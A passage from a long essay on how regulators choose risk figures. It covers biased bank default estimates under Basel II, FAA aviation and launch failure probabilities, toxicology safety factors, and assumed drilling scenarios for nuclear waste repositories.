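Banks have a financial reason to prefer low estimates of risk. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses if borrowers fail to repay. Under the original Basel rules of 1988, banks sorted assets into a few broad classes, and every asset in a class needed the same proportion of capital. The second set of rules, Basel II, allowed a bank to use its own models once its supervisor had approved them. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to meet its obligations within a year. (This sense of "default" is unrelated to default values.) A fixed formula then converts the estimate into a capital requirement, so a lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs.

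Germany introduced these rules in 2007. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, the 45 largest of which adopted the models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time over up to five years, which created something close to an experiment. During those years, the same bank estimated default probabilities both for loans where the estimate determined how much capital it had to hold and for loans where it did not. Some companies had borrowed from two such banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks were estimating the probability that the same company would default, but a low estimate reduced required capital only at the bank that had moved its loan.

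For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. Required capital falls less than proportionally with the estimate, so it was about 12.5% to 17.5% lower for a typical borrower.

The lower estimates were also less accurate. Between 2008 and 2012, the loans already under the new system had an average estimated default probability of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. The other loans had an average estimate of 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% of them defaulted each year. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates for the first group, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more.

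The gap persisted through the recovery from the financial crisis. The crisis could have made any forecast look optimistic, but it affected both groups of loans, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The approved models were also better at predicting which borrowers would default, so supervisors had not approved the worst models first. As with the ammonia plant, the estimates ranked the risks well but did not measure their level accurately.

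Three further findings point to self-interest:

- The understatement was largest where it saved the most capital: among low-risk borrowers, for whom the formula is steepest.
- Banks that were short of capital, and banks for which lending was a larger part of the business, reported lower estimates for the same company.
- Interest rates, which the researchers inferred from company accounts, averaged 8.8% on loans under the new system and 7.9% on the others. The banks were charging more for loans that they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

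The banks do not seem to have simply lowered their existing estimates, because a loan's estimate did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new system. The understatement was greater for loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives changed how well the models performed, and do not allege fraud. This makes the problem harder to police, because a supervisor looking for suspicious revisions would have found few. The understatement occurred even though supervisors had examined each model before approving it and banks had to validate the models every year.

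The large banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not, partly because smaller banks could not afford the systems required for approval.

### Separating bias from disagreement

In the United States, supervisors collect estimates of a borrower's chance of default from large banks that share a loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used these records to compare 15 banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same quarter from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks.

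Plosser and Santos found several results that count against an innocent explanation of that pattern, in which a bank that is relaxed about risk holds little capital and also sincerely believes that its borrowers are safe. The link between capital and estimates remained when they allowed for each bank's lasting characteristics, which would include its general attitude to risk. The link was stronger for large exposures, and for private companies, where a bank has more discretion. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged, although a bank that sincerely thought its borrowers safe should have priced its loans accordingly.

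The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2014 paper, banks' estimates of default probability differ by up to one percentage point between banks with low and high capital. That is enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third, and the capital requirement depends on that value. Slides presenting *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* put the reduction at up to 20%.

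*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared the default probabilities that nine large US banks assigned to the same loans. The probabilities differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Many banks did differ consistently in the share of a loan they expected to lose after a default.

A depot with one tank cannot expect its random errors to cancel out, as some do across a bank's thousands of loans. If the regulator receives only one estimate of one operator's reliability, an honest error can lead to a wrong approval as easily as a biased one.

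Some disagreement between estimates reflects knowledge that a regulator would want to keep. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace differences between lenders' estimates for the same loan to their credit models, their incentives and their access to private information. A lender that knows more about a borrower than the others do should give a different estimate. Requiring all lenders to use a single value would discard this private information along with the bias.

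Sometimes the two causes are impossible to tell apart. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government in order to secure funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they did not communicate with their engineers.

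The Shuttle eventually flew 135 times and was lost twice. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been less than one in a million. At a loss rate of 1 in 100 flights, it would have been about 39%. An organisation seeking approval may therefore submit an estimate that differs from a good one its engineers already have. A regulator that asks only for the official figure would not learn about the other estimate, which is a reason to ask for the engineers' working estimates as well.

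### Letting the bank estimate only some of the numbers

Basel II let banks choose between two versions of the model-based approach. In the foundation version, the bank estimates the probability of default, and the rules supply standard values for other parameters, such as the share of the loan the bank would lose. In the advanced version, the bank estimates these too.

Take a loan of €1 million with a 2% chance of default and a 45% loss if default occurs. The expected loss is €9,000. A bank that understates the default probability by a quarter brings this down to €6,750. If it also understates the share lost by a quarter, the figure drops to about €5,060. Fixing the share lost leaves the first error in place but prevents the second from compounding it. (The actual capital formula is more complicated than this product, but understatements compound there too.)

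Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk under both versions, but much more under the advanced one. This fits Firestone and Rezende's finding that banks differ consistently in the share of a loan they expect to lose. The difference between the versions is some evidence that a regulator can reduce bias by setting part of a calculation itself and leaving the rest to the applicant. It is not conclusive, because banks chose their version, and those that chose the advanced one may have differed in other ways.

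The Basel Committee restricted the models further in its final reforms, agreed in 2017. The reforms set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for loans to companies. They also require a bank's total risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives 100 and a bank's models give 60, the bank must use 72.5.

A floor of this kind limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, but it does not ensure that the estimates are honest. A bank whose models should give 90 can still adjust them to give 80 without reaching the floor. A bank already at the floor has less reason to pay for a more accurate estimate, because it may change nothing.

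The Committee withdrew all internal models for operational risk and substituted a standard formula. Operational risk covers losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and failed computer systems. Much of it comes from rare, very large losses, so any one bank has few cases with which to test a model. Banks kept their models for many ordinary loans, where defaults are common enough to test a model against.

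### Evidence in favour of applicants' estimates

More recent European figures are better than the German ones. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, compared banks' estimates with actual defaults on loans to small and medium-sized companies, using data the European Banking Authority collected between 2017 and 2024. On average, the estimated default probabilities were 1.5 times the actual default rate, so the banks as a group overstated the risk.

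An average can hide individual banks that underestimate their default rates. For the bottom tenth of banks, the estimate was about half the actual rate. The comparison also makes banks' estimates look better in good years, when defaults fall below the long-run average that the estimates are supposed to reflect. Casellina and colleagues therefore applied a statistical test to each bank's rating grades. If a grade contains 1,000 borrowers, each with an estimated default probability of 1%, the bank should expect about 10 defaults a year. If that estimate were correct and defaults were independent, 20 or more would occur less than 1% of the time, so a supervisor who saw 20 would conclude that the estimate was too low.

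A recession pushes many companies into default together, and one bad year often follows another, so 20 defaults are weaker evidence of underestimated risk than they would be if defaults were independent. The simple test, which assumes independence, found that risk was underestimated for 16.7% of lending in this category. When the researchers allowed for both kinds of correlation, the share fell to about 3%. It also declined in recent years, which the researchers think is probably due to better data and larger safety margins in the estimates. Correcting the underestimates would lower the banks' main capital ratio by only 0.04 to 0.1 percentage points.

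These results do not refute the German study, which covered earlier years and a different set of loans, but they suggest that applicants can supply adequate numbers when a supervisor can compare the estimates with many outcomes. The comparison works for small companies because there are many of them. A bank with 100 large corporate borrowers, each with a 0.05% chance of default a year, would expect one default in 20 years, so its supervisor would wait a long time to learn whether 0.05% was right. Even the highest recalculated frequency for the refrigerated ammonia tank was one rupture in 2 million years, which is far too rare to check this way. Comparing estimates with outcomes therefore gives the least protection for rare events, where applicants have the most freedom to choose a number.

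Uniform numbers also distort what banks do, as the trade associations that opposed the Basel Committee's proposal warned. The 1988 rules put most loans to companies in a single class. This left banks no estimates to skew, but it rewarded them for lending to riskier companies. Evidence of this kind of behaviour also comes from a source without the associations' stake in the outcome.

Santos and two co-authors (2018) examined rules that base banks' capital requirements on credit ratings, so that all loans with the same rating count as equally risky. Loans with the same rating can differ in how badly they would do in a general downturn, and the more exposed ones pay higher interest. Banks with less capital chose syndicated loans with more of this exposure. Splitting borrowers into finer classes should reduce the problem, because loans within each class would vary less. But ratings are already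 finer than the 1988 rules, which put all companies in a single class, and banks still exploited differences between loans with the same rating.

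## Choosing the value

A regulator that has decided to fix a factor may be able to set the published value by counting trials, carrying forward a historical rate, using a rate from similar systems or asking experts. If none of these helps, it can pick a round number as a matter of policy. The available evidence limits which methods are possible, but with any of them someone has to decide how much caution to add.

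### Counting trials

Suppose operators at a group of petrol depots complete 300 unannounced alarm drills without a miss. The observed failure rate is zero, but putting zero into the multiplication would make the whole risk of an overflow zero. The regulator can instead use an upper confidence bound, the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with the record. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

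(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 drills without a miss, the bound is 1%; one miss would raise it to about 1.6%.

This method suits trials that are independent, resemble real use and are numerous enough to give a useful bound. Twenty clean drills give a bound of about 14%, and a depot would fail with that figure even if its operators were excellent. The bound reflects the regulator's ignorance as well as the risk, so it falls as clean drills accumulate, even if the operators have not improved. That gives owners a reason to run more drills. The method is impractical for very rare failures, because it takes 3 million clean trials to support a figure of one in a million.

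The 95% level is a convention, and the regulator cannot determine from the drills which level to use. At 80%, the formula becomes roughly 1.6/n, and the same 300 drills support a figure of about 0.5%.

### When experts supply a range

For a factor with no trials, a regulator can ask a panel of experts for a range and publish a high percentile of it. Suppose a panel thinks the depot operator's failure probability has a 50% chance of exceeding 1 in 80, a 25% chance of exceeding 1 in 40, and a 5% chance of exceeding 1 in 15. Which figure to publish depends on how bad an overestimate would be compared with an underestimate.

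Let each unit of overstatement cost 1 and each unit of understatement cost k. Now raise the published value by a small step. If the truth lies below the value, the step adds 1 to the cost, and if the truth lies above, it saves k. Write F for the probability that the truth lies below the published value. The regulator should keep raising the value until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

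k × (1 − F) = F, so F = k/(k + 1)

The best single value is the median when k = 1, the 75th percentile when k = 3, and the 95th percentile when k = 19. The first depot meets the threshold only if the operator failure probability is at most 1 in 50 (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00002). With the same panel opinion, the depot therefore passes if k = 1, because the value is 1 in 80, and fails if k = 3, because the value is 1 in 40.

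The formula assumes that the harm grows in proportion to the error. That is false for a single application, where an error does harm only if it changes the verdict. The assumption is more reasonable for a value that many applicants will use, since a larger error will change more verdicts. If large understatements are disproportionately harmful, the regulator should choose a higher percentile than the formula gives.

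Choosing k is a policy judgment because it weighs different kinds of loss to different people. The depot's neighbours may die in a fire if the value is too low, while the company and its customers pay for an unnecessary shutoff if it is too high. Specialists in alarm response have no special knowledge of how to weigh these losses against each other. More research would bring the percentiles closer together, so the choice of k would matter less, but it would not show that any one k was right. An expert asked only for "a cautious estimate" has to pick a k privately. It is better for the regulator to ask for the whole range, choose the percentile itself and publish its reason.

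A high percentile can also be misleading if the analyst's stated range is too narrow, as ranges were in the European reliability exercise. The value an expert gives as the 95th percentile may really be a much lower percentile. Averaging experts' percentiles can make this worse. If one expert's 95th percentile is 1 in 100 and another's is 1 in 5, the average is about 1 in 10, which may be well below what the second expert considers quite possible. Combining the two full distributions and then taking the percentile preserves more of the disagreement.

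### Aviation's published probabilities

Aviation has enough records to estimate future rates from historical ones. The FAA's list of accepted probabilities, in Appendix E of its advisory circular 25.1309-1B, draws on FAA-sponsored studies by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). One NLR study gives rates of 1.5 rejected takeoffs per 10,000 flights and 4 cargo compartment fires per 100 million flights. A manufacturer would need records of 250 million flights to expect ten cargo fires. A regulator with access to data from many airlines is in a much better position to supply the figure. Applying it to future flights is reasonable as long as they resemble the recorded ones.

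For six conditions, the FAA prints an older figure beside one from an NLR study:

| Condition | Older figure, per flight | NLR figure, per flight | Older ÷ NLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headwind above 25 knots at takeoff and landing | 1 in 100 | 5 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Tailwind above 10 knots at takeoff and landing | 1 in 100 | 3 in 1,000 | 3.3 |
| Crosswind above 20 knots at takeoff and landing | 1 in 100 | 3 in 1,000 | 3.3 |
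| Aircraft exceeds its maximum operating speed | 1 in 100 | 2 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Flight condition resulting in a stall | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100 million | 200 |
| Flight condition requiring a stall warning | 1 in 100 | 4 in 1 million | 2,500 |

Five of the six older figures are 1 in 100, although the NLR rates for those five conditions vary by a factor of more than 1,000. The older figures look like round numbers that somebody thought safe enough. If the NLR rates are right, 1 in 100 included a safety margin of a factor of 2 for headwinds and 2,500 for stall warnings, a difference that is unlikely to have been intended. The two sets of figures may partly reflect different definitions, since analysts can disagree about when a flight condition requires a stall warning.

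The 2,500-fold difference between the two figures changes how reliable a stall warning system must be. Suppose that flying without a stall warning when one was needed would be catastrophic, and that the flight lasts an hour. To meet the threshold of one in a billion, the warning system could fail on no more than one flight in 10 million with the older figure, but on one in 4,000 with the NLR figure. The NLR figure would make the numerical requirement far weaker, although the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would still apply. The appendix gives no rule for choosing between the two figures, so a manufacturer has a reason to pick the lower one. A regulator that publishes two values for a factor should say which is the default.

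Multiplying the two probabilities is also wrong if the condition and the failure share a cause. For example, ice can bring an aircraft closer to a stall and block the sensors that should warn of it.

Published rates need checking too. For fuel jettison, the FAA gives 1.5 in 10,000 per flight and 2.5 in 10,000 per flight hour. Dividing the first by the second implies an average flight of 36 minutes, which is odd for aircraft large enough to need to jettison fuel. The same calculation for exceeding the maximum speed gives nearly seven hours. The data may come from different fleets, or one of the entries may be a misprint. Unlike a misprint in one applicant's safety case, a misprint in a published value can affect every application that uses it.

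The list gives "No accepted standard data" for some conditions, including air temperatures below −70°C and icing worse than the aircraft's certification covers. An applicant who wants to use a probability below 1 for such a condition has to justify it. If a heater's failure matters only below −70°C, the manufacturer must assume that every flight is that cold or provide temperature records for the routes. This is a good rule where nobody has data, because a probability of 1 cannot understate the risk and the applicant has a reason to collect evidence. It does not work for frequencies, which have no natural maximum. A regulator with no data on how many overrun deliveries a depot has in a year cannot use 1 as the default, because there might be five.

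The best-known round number in the FAA's guidance is the threshold itself, one in a billion. The FAA has kept it since the Concorde era because aircraft built under the whole method, including fail-safe design and qualitative review, have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA also says that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The service record therefore supports the number only in combination with the other rules. An industry that copied the number without the ban on single failures could not cite aviation's safety record as evidence for it. The FAA also warns that its accepted probabilities may not suit other regulations.

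### Rockets with few or no flights

A new rocket has no flight record, so the regulator has to use a failure rate from similar rockets. In the United States, a company applying for a launch licence must calculate the risk to the public, and the chance that the rocket fails is one of the main inputs. Section 450.131 of the federal launch regulations requires the estimate for a vehicle or stage with fewer than two flights to account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances", but it does not set a value.

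In 2000, the FAA proposed setting the value itself, according to its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). The proposal would have assigned every rocket a failure probability of 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15. The rocket's own record would have counted only after 30 flights. The guide calls this method rigid and replaces it with one based on flight records.

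In the records, experienced developers failed much less often than inexperienced ones. Between 1980 and 2002, developers that had never launched a rocket successfully failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 attempts with new rockets. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the experienced developers would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

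For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the guide starts from the upper limit of a 60% two-sided confidence interval for the similar flights. The FAA interprets this as leaving a 20% chance that the true failure probability is higher. On that interpretation, the limit is the 80th percentile, which corresponds to k = 4. After two flights, the guide switches to the rocket's own record and uses the midpoint of the interval.

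| Record | 2000 proposal | 2005 guide |
|---|---|---|
| No flights, developer has never succeeded | 0.31 | about 0.86 |
| No flights, experienced developer | 0.31 | about 0.40 |
| 2 flights, no failures | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 8 flights, 2 failures | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 8 flights, no failures | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 10 flights, no failures | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The first two values in the right-hand column come from applying the guide's rule to the 1980–2002 records, and the others come from the guide's table. The single value of 0.31 would have been easy to apply, but compared with these values it was far too low for a beginner's first rocket and more than four times too high for a rocket with ten clean flights.

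The guide also has an awkward step when a beginner's first two flights succeed. The estimated failure probability falls from 0.86 to 0.28, partly because the guide switches from an upper limit to a midpoint. With an upper limit, it would have fallen only to 0.55. The FAA defends the midpoint as reasonable and consistent with current practice, and it can move the estimate anywhere within the interval if, for example, it finds poor quality control. It also accepts a simple alternative that adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. For eight flights without a failure, this gives 1/10, close to the guide's 0.09, so the choice between the two formulas makes little difference once a rocket has flown several times.

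The value depends heavily on which rockets count as similar. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft guidance document, lists factors for judging similarity, such as the design, the maturity of the technology, the company's safety programme and its approach to testing. Companies that fly early and learn from failures generally lose more of their first rockets than those that try to remove weaknesses before launch. An operator may also weight each earlier flight between 0 and 1 according to how similar it is.

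Borrowing a rate this way gives the applicant back some discretion. Suppose an experienced developer starts from the record of 5 failures in 18 flights, but argues that three of the failed rockets had boosters unlike its own and should count half. The record becomes 3.5 failures in 16.5 flights, and the failure rate falls from 28% to 21%. The FAA wants a logical reason for each criterion and suggests testing whether the groups differ statistically. With 18 flights, very few subdivisions would pass such a test, which is a reason for the regulator to define the classes itself and keep them broad.

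Like flight length in aviation, the division of failures between a rocket's stages has no single conservative value, because a division that is conservative at one launch site can understate the risk at another. In an example from the draft, the data suggest an equal split between a rocket's two stages, give or take 10 percentage points. Launches from Vandenberg in California expose more people during the first stage, while launches from Cape Canaveral in Florida expose more during the second. The FAA would therefore have the operator assign 60% of the failures to the first stage at Vandenberg and 40% at Cape Canaveral.

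### Toxicology's round numbers

The factor of 100 in the FDA's rule for food additives is, by convention, the product of two tenfold uncertainty factors. One allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. Toxicologists often add another factor of ten when the evidence is limited, for example when the animals received the chemical for only a short time. This third factor would cut an acceptable daily intake from 0.5 to 0.05 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so an additive that heavy consumers eat at a rate of 0.3 milligrams per kilogram a day would fail instead of passing.

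Nobody measures these factors for each additive. The true difference between rats and people might be threefold for one chemical and twentyfold for another, so a uniform factor of ten gives uneven protection, much as the FAA's 1 in 100 did for winds and stall warnings. A round number is easiest to defend when a regulator has many similar decisions to make and little data on each. It is at least obviously a convention, whereas a factor of 8.3 would wrongly suggest that someone had measured it.

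Cautious values are also useful for screening. The National Academies committee of 1994 noted that EPA could not afford a full assessment of each of the 189 listed air pollutants. It recommended starting with inexpensive methods that err on the side of caution and spending more only where the results justified it. A chemical that looks safe even with a pessimistic value needs no further work. If it looks dangerous, the assessor still has to find out whether it is or whether the pessimistic value made it look that way.

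EPA's main default for chemicals that cause cancer was to assume that, at low doses, the risk is proportional to the dose. EPA needed an assumption because animal tests use high doses, since a risk of one in a million would never show up in a few hundred rats. Under this default, if a dose of 1 unit carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, a dose of 0.001 units carries a risk of 1 in a million. But if the chemical causes no cancer below a threshold of 0.01 units, the risk at 0.001 units is zero. Anyone who wanted EPA to assume a threshold for a particular chemical had to provide "adequate evidence" of how the chemical causes cancer.

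The straight-line assumption is usually cautious, but it is not guaranteed to be. When EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed dioxins in 1989, it warned that the assumption might overestimate or underestimate the risk. The board urged EPA to develop a model based on the biology, but did not support changing the risk estimate on the evidence then available.

### The dispute over plausible conservatism

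Members of the 1994 committee disagreed over how cautious such defaults should be. Some favoured "plausible conservatism", which means using models that have scientific support and are unlikely to understate the risk by much. Others wanted EPA to calculate the risk most likely to be true given current knowledge. The committee concluded that the choice was ultimately one of policy and made no recommendation. Some members objected that experts ought to be heard on the question, and that declining to recommend anything was itself a policy choice. Instead of making a recommendation, the committee printed papers by three of its members. Adam Finkel argued for plausible conservatism, while Roger McClellan and Warner North argued for fuller use of the science.

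The case for plausible conservatism is strongest when two theories disagree completely. Finkel's example was a chemical whose risk is either unacceptably high or zero, depending on which of two theories is correct. Suppose scientists think there is a 60% chance that it is harmless. The most likely risk is then zero, and a regulator that used this figure would do nothing about a 40% chance of serious harm. Averaging the two theories gives 40% of the high figure. That could fall below the threshold, even though the risk is unacceptable if the pessimistic theory is right. A conservative regulator uses the high figure for as long as the pessimistic theory remains plausible. Finkel compared the problem to leaving for the airport. Someone who allows only for the average journey will miss a lot of flights, which is much worse than waiting at the gate.

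In their reply to Finkel in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, McClellan and North objected to using conservatism as the test for replacing a default. They did not object to choosing defaults conservatively, which they thought EPA already did. As they read Finkel's proposal, new science could displace a default only if it made the default implausible or if a plausible alternative gave a higher risk. Evidence that a risk was lower would then face a much harder test than evidence that it was higher. They expected this to discourage research and keep risk estimates at the default levels.

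The default method, for example, put the upper estimate of the cancer risk from breathing air with 1 part per million of formaldehyde at 0.016. Researchers then measured how much formaldehyde actually reached the tissue where tumours might form, by looking for the links it creates between DNA and proteins. Data from rats lowered the upper estimate to 0.0028, and data from monkeys lowered it to 0.00033. The lower limit was zero throughout. If the monkey data are a good guide to people, a regulator that kept the default would have overstated the upper estimate about fiftyfold.

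McClellan and North also argued that if scientists give officials a single number based on conservative assumptions, whoever chose the assumptions has in effect made the regulatory decision. Excessive caution about one chemical can also divert effort from another. They reported that some scientists thought the government too strict about pesticide residues in processed food and too lax about radon in homes. They wanted officials to see the range of possible risks and their probabilities, and to add any caution openly.

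They also used the airport to make this point. A traveller might learn that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5% chance of needing more than an hour. Under the formula, a traveller with k = 3 would allow about 30 minutes, and one with k = 19 close to an hour. Both have the same information, but only the traveller knows how much it matters to catch the plane.

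This is a strong argument against letting scientists choose k without saying so, but a weaker one against using a single conservative value. A regulator cannot compare a range with an acceptance threshold until somebody chooses a point in the range or sets a rule for how much of it may lie above the threshold. For a default value, the regulator can make that choice in advance and publish the scientists' distribution, its chosen k and the resulting value. The value judgment would then be open, as McClellan and North wanted, and the default could still be as cautious as Finkel wanted.

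The remaining disagreement is about what evidence should replace a published value. McClellan and North expected new science to typically lower both the estimated risk and the uncertainty, as it did for formaldehyde. But where applicants pay for the research, the studies they submit would tend to lower the estimates even if the defaults were right on average, because a company that finds a higher risk has little reason to submit the result.

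## Assuming the event happens, specifying the attacker or limiting the claim

Estimates from trials, historical rates, similar systems and expert panels all need some evidence. Nobody has evidence on whether a driller will hit a nuclear waste store 6,000 years from now, and there is very little on whether terrorists will attack a particular reactor next year. A regulator can still write a rule for such cases. It can tell the applicant to assume that the event happens, prescribe one version of it, describe the attacker, cap the credit it gives for a safeguard, or leave the factor out of the calculation.

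### Harm from a rocket that has already failed

US launch regulations limit the expected casualties from a whole launch to 0.0001, a figure that takes account of how likely the rocket is to fail. A separate rule covers accidents that could hurt many people at once. As the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) explains, an operator must protect people outside controlled areas in one of three ways:

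- by fitting a system that ends the flight before a failing rocket can endanger them
- by showing that no reasonably foreseeable failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties
- by establishing a record of reliability that the FAA accepts as sufficient

The 0.001 limit is a conditional assessment. The applicant takes the expected casualties from a failure and divides out the probability of that failure:

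conditional expected casualties = expected casualties from the failure ÷ probability of the failure

The FAA says that this avoids dependence on the rocket's failure probability. One reason to limit consequences, according to slides in the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021), is that society is often less tolerant of one accident with ten casualties than of ten accidents with one casualty each.

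Suppose a rocket breaks up into 100 fragments, each with a 1% chance of landing in a town of 2,000 people. If a fragment does land there, each resident has a one in a million chance of serious injury or death. The numbers are invented, but the formula is a simplified one from the FAA's guidance:

100 × 0.01 × 2,000 × 0.000001 = 0.002

The figure of 0.002 is twice the limit. It stays the same whether the rocket fails on one flight in 100 or one in 10,000, so arguing for a lower failure probability doesn't help the company pass this test. The company could instead choose a path further from the town or use the abort system.

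The applicant still has to show what happens after the failure, including how the rocket breaks up, where the wind carries the pieces and how well buildings shelter the people inside. The FAA wants at least 300 simulated failures for each type of failure in each interval of flight, and 75% confidence that the result is below the limit. The applicant must also identify the possible failures, and any it misses are left out of the result. A failure is "reasonably foreseeable" if a methodical assessment of the whole system would identify it, whatever its probability. The FAA does not accept brainstorming as a substitute for that assessment.

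Averaging can also make the test give the wrong result. Suppose an engine failure during one particular second would cause 0.05 expected casualties, while a failure in any of the other 99 seconds would drop the debris in the sea. If the engine is equally likely to fail in any second, the average over all 100 seconds is 0.0005, which passes. The FAA therefore asks for intervals of one second or less, unless the applicant shows that a longer one captures the risk. Averaging across types of failure causes the same problem, because a common, harmless failure can hide a rare, deadly one. It would also make the result depend on how likely each type is, which the rule was meant to avoid, so the FAA applies the limit to each type separately.

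Expected casualties also do not show how large an accident could be. A 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring one person and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of injuring 1,000 people both give 0.001 expected casualties, although the rule exists to prevent the second kind of accident. The FAA allows applicants to propose other measures.

The conditional limit applies in addition to the ordinary limit, which covers the whole launch. If every possible failure were exactly at the conditional limit of 0.001, a rocket that failed on 10% of its launches would just meet the ordinary limit. A new rocket with a 40% chance of failure would be at four times the ordinary limit.

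Aircraft certification combines the two kinds of limit in a similar way. The FAA limits the risk that remains once a hidden failure is present, and it also normally allows the hidden failure to be present no more than 1/1,000 of the time. If the hidden failure is present that often, the second failure can occur no more than about once in a million hours for the combination to meet the ordinary threshold.

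For some brake failures, the FAA does not use a probability. The circumstances vary too much for anyone to determine how often such a failure would occur or how it would end, so the rule instead requires that a single failure no more than double the stopping distance under braking.

### One borehole at Yucca Mountain

In 1992, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether anyone could make a scientifically supportable prediction of the probability that people would break into a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, over 10,000 years. In the *Executive Summary* of its report, the Academy's committee answered no, because it could not predict human behaviour, including which minerals people would want, how they would search for them, and whether they would notice that they had drilled into waste and repair the damage. It did think scientists could bound the probabilities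 of earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and climate change at the site for about a million years.

The committee recommended that the applicant calculate the consequences of a stylised intrusion, and considered one borehole of a specified diameter drilled through a waste canister to the aquifer below. The resulting risk would have to meet the same limit as the risk from an undisturbed repository, because a suitable repository should still isolate the waste acceptably after some type of intrusion. The applicant would get no credit for the chance that nobody ever drills there. However, the test is less severe than it sounds, because a single borehole damages only one of thousands of canisters.

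The committee took a similar view of the people who might be exposed. Their dose depends on where they live, what they eat and whether they drink from a local well, and scientists cannot predict any of these for the distant future. The preface to the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) calls the choice of assumptions "ultimately a matter for policy judgment". The committee wanted EPA to set a scenario through public rulemaking, and advised against making the applicant propose and defend one. The members did not fully agree on what EPA should assume, and one published a personal statement arguing that only one of the report's two approaches was appropriate. When the regulator chooses the scenario, people can still dispute it, but they do so once, in public, rather than in each application.

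EPA (2001) drew on the report in its final standards for the site. Under these standards, the applicant must assume a single borehole, drilled with present-day methods in search of groundwater, that passes through a degraded waste package and into the aquifer. The applicant must still work out when the packages will be weak enough for a driller to go through one without noticing, and how water would then carry the waste through the rock.

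Prescribing one scenario in effect gives every other scenario a probability of zero. The calculation omits a second borehole and the dose to drillers who bring waste to the surface, although the committee recognised that this dose could be high. The applicant also gets no credit for choosing a site where drilling is unlikely, since it would assume one borehole whether the site was under a barren mountain or an oil field.

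### A century of drilling at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

EPA's rules use a drilling rate for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from the nuclear weapons programme. The plant is in the Delaware Basin, where companies drill for oil and gas. *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the applicant, the US Department of Energy, to assume that people will drill at random times and places in the basin, at the rate of the previous 100 years and with the methods in use at the time of the application. A companion rule, reproduced by FindLaw (2025), sets the chance of mining at 1 in 100 per century, or about 63% over 10,000 years.

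The Yucca Mountain committee's objection applies here too, because the past century of drilling says little about the next hundred centuries. But anyone can count wells, so the applicant has little room to choose a favourable rate. The Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2022) counted 32,079 boreholes deep enough to reach the repository, in a basin of 23,102.1 square kilometres. For a period of 10,000 years, this gives:

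32,079 × 10,000 ÷ (23,102.1 × 100) = 138.9 boreholes per square kilometre

The figure in the original 1996 application was 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre of repository. By 2023 it had reached 141.6, according to the Department of Energy's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2023), and the department expects it to keep rising for many years. The calculation now includes about three times as many boreholes for the same area.

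The rate is rising because each year's new wells enter the count while very few wells from a century ago drop out. If drilling stopped tomorrow, wells from the current boom would stay in the count for up to a century. The rule also applies the rate for 10,000 years, though the oil will presumably run out before then, so it may greatly overstate drilling in the long run. But the 1996 figure was only a third of what the same method gives today, so a historical rate is not necessarily conservative.

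Drilling methods have changed as well. In its 1996 application, the Department of Energy reported that companies seldom drilled horizontally in the area because of the cost. All 27 wells completed near the plant in the year to August 2022 had horizontal sections. The department has updated its application about every five years, which limits how far the assumed methods can fall behind current practice.

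The original application also used lower drilling rates for the first 700 years, according to EPA (1998). The Yucca Mountain committee, by contrast, found no technical basis for predicting how long markers and records would keep people away.

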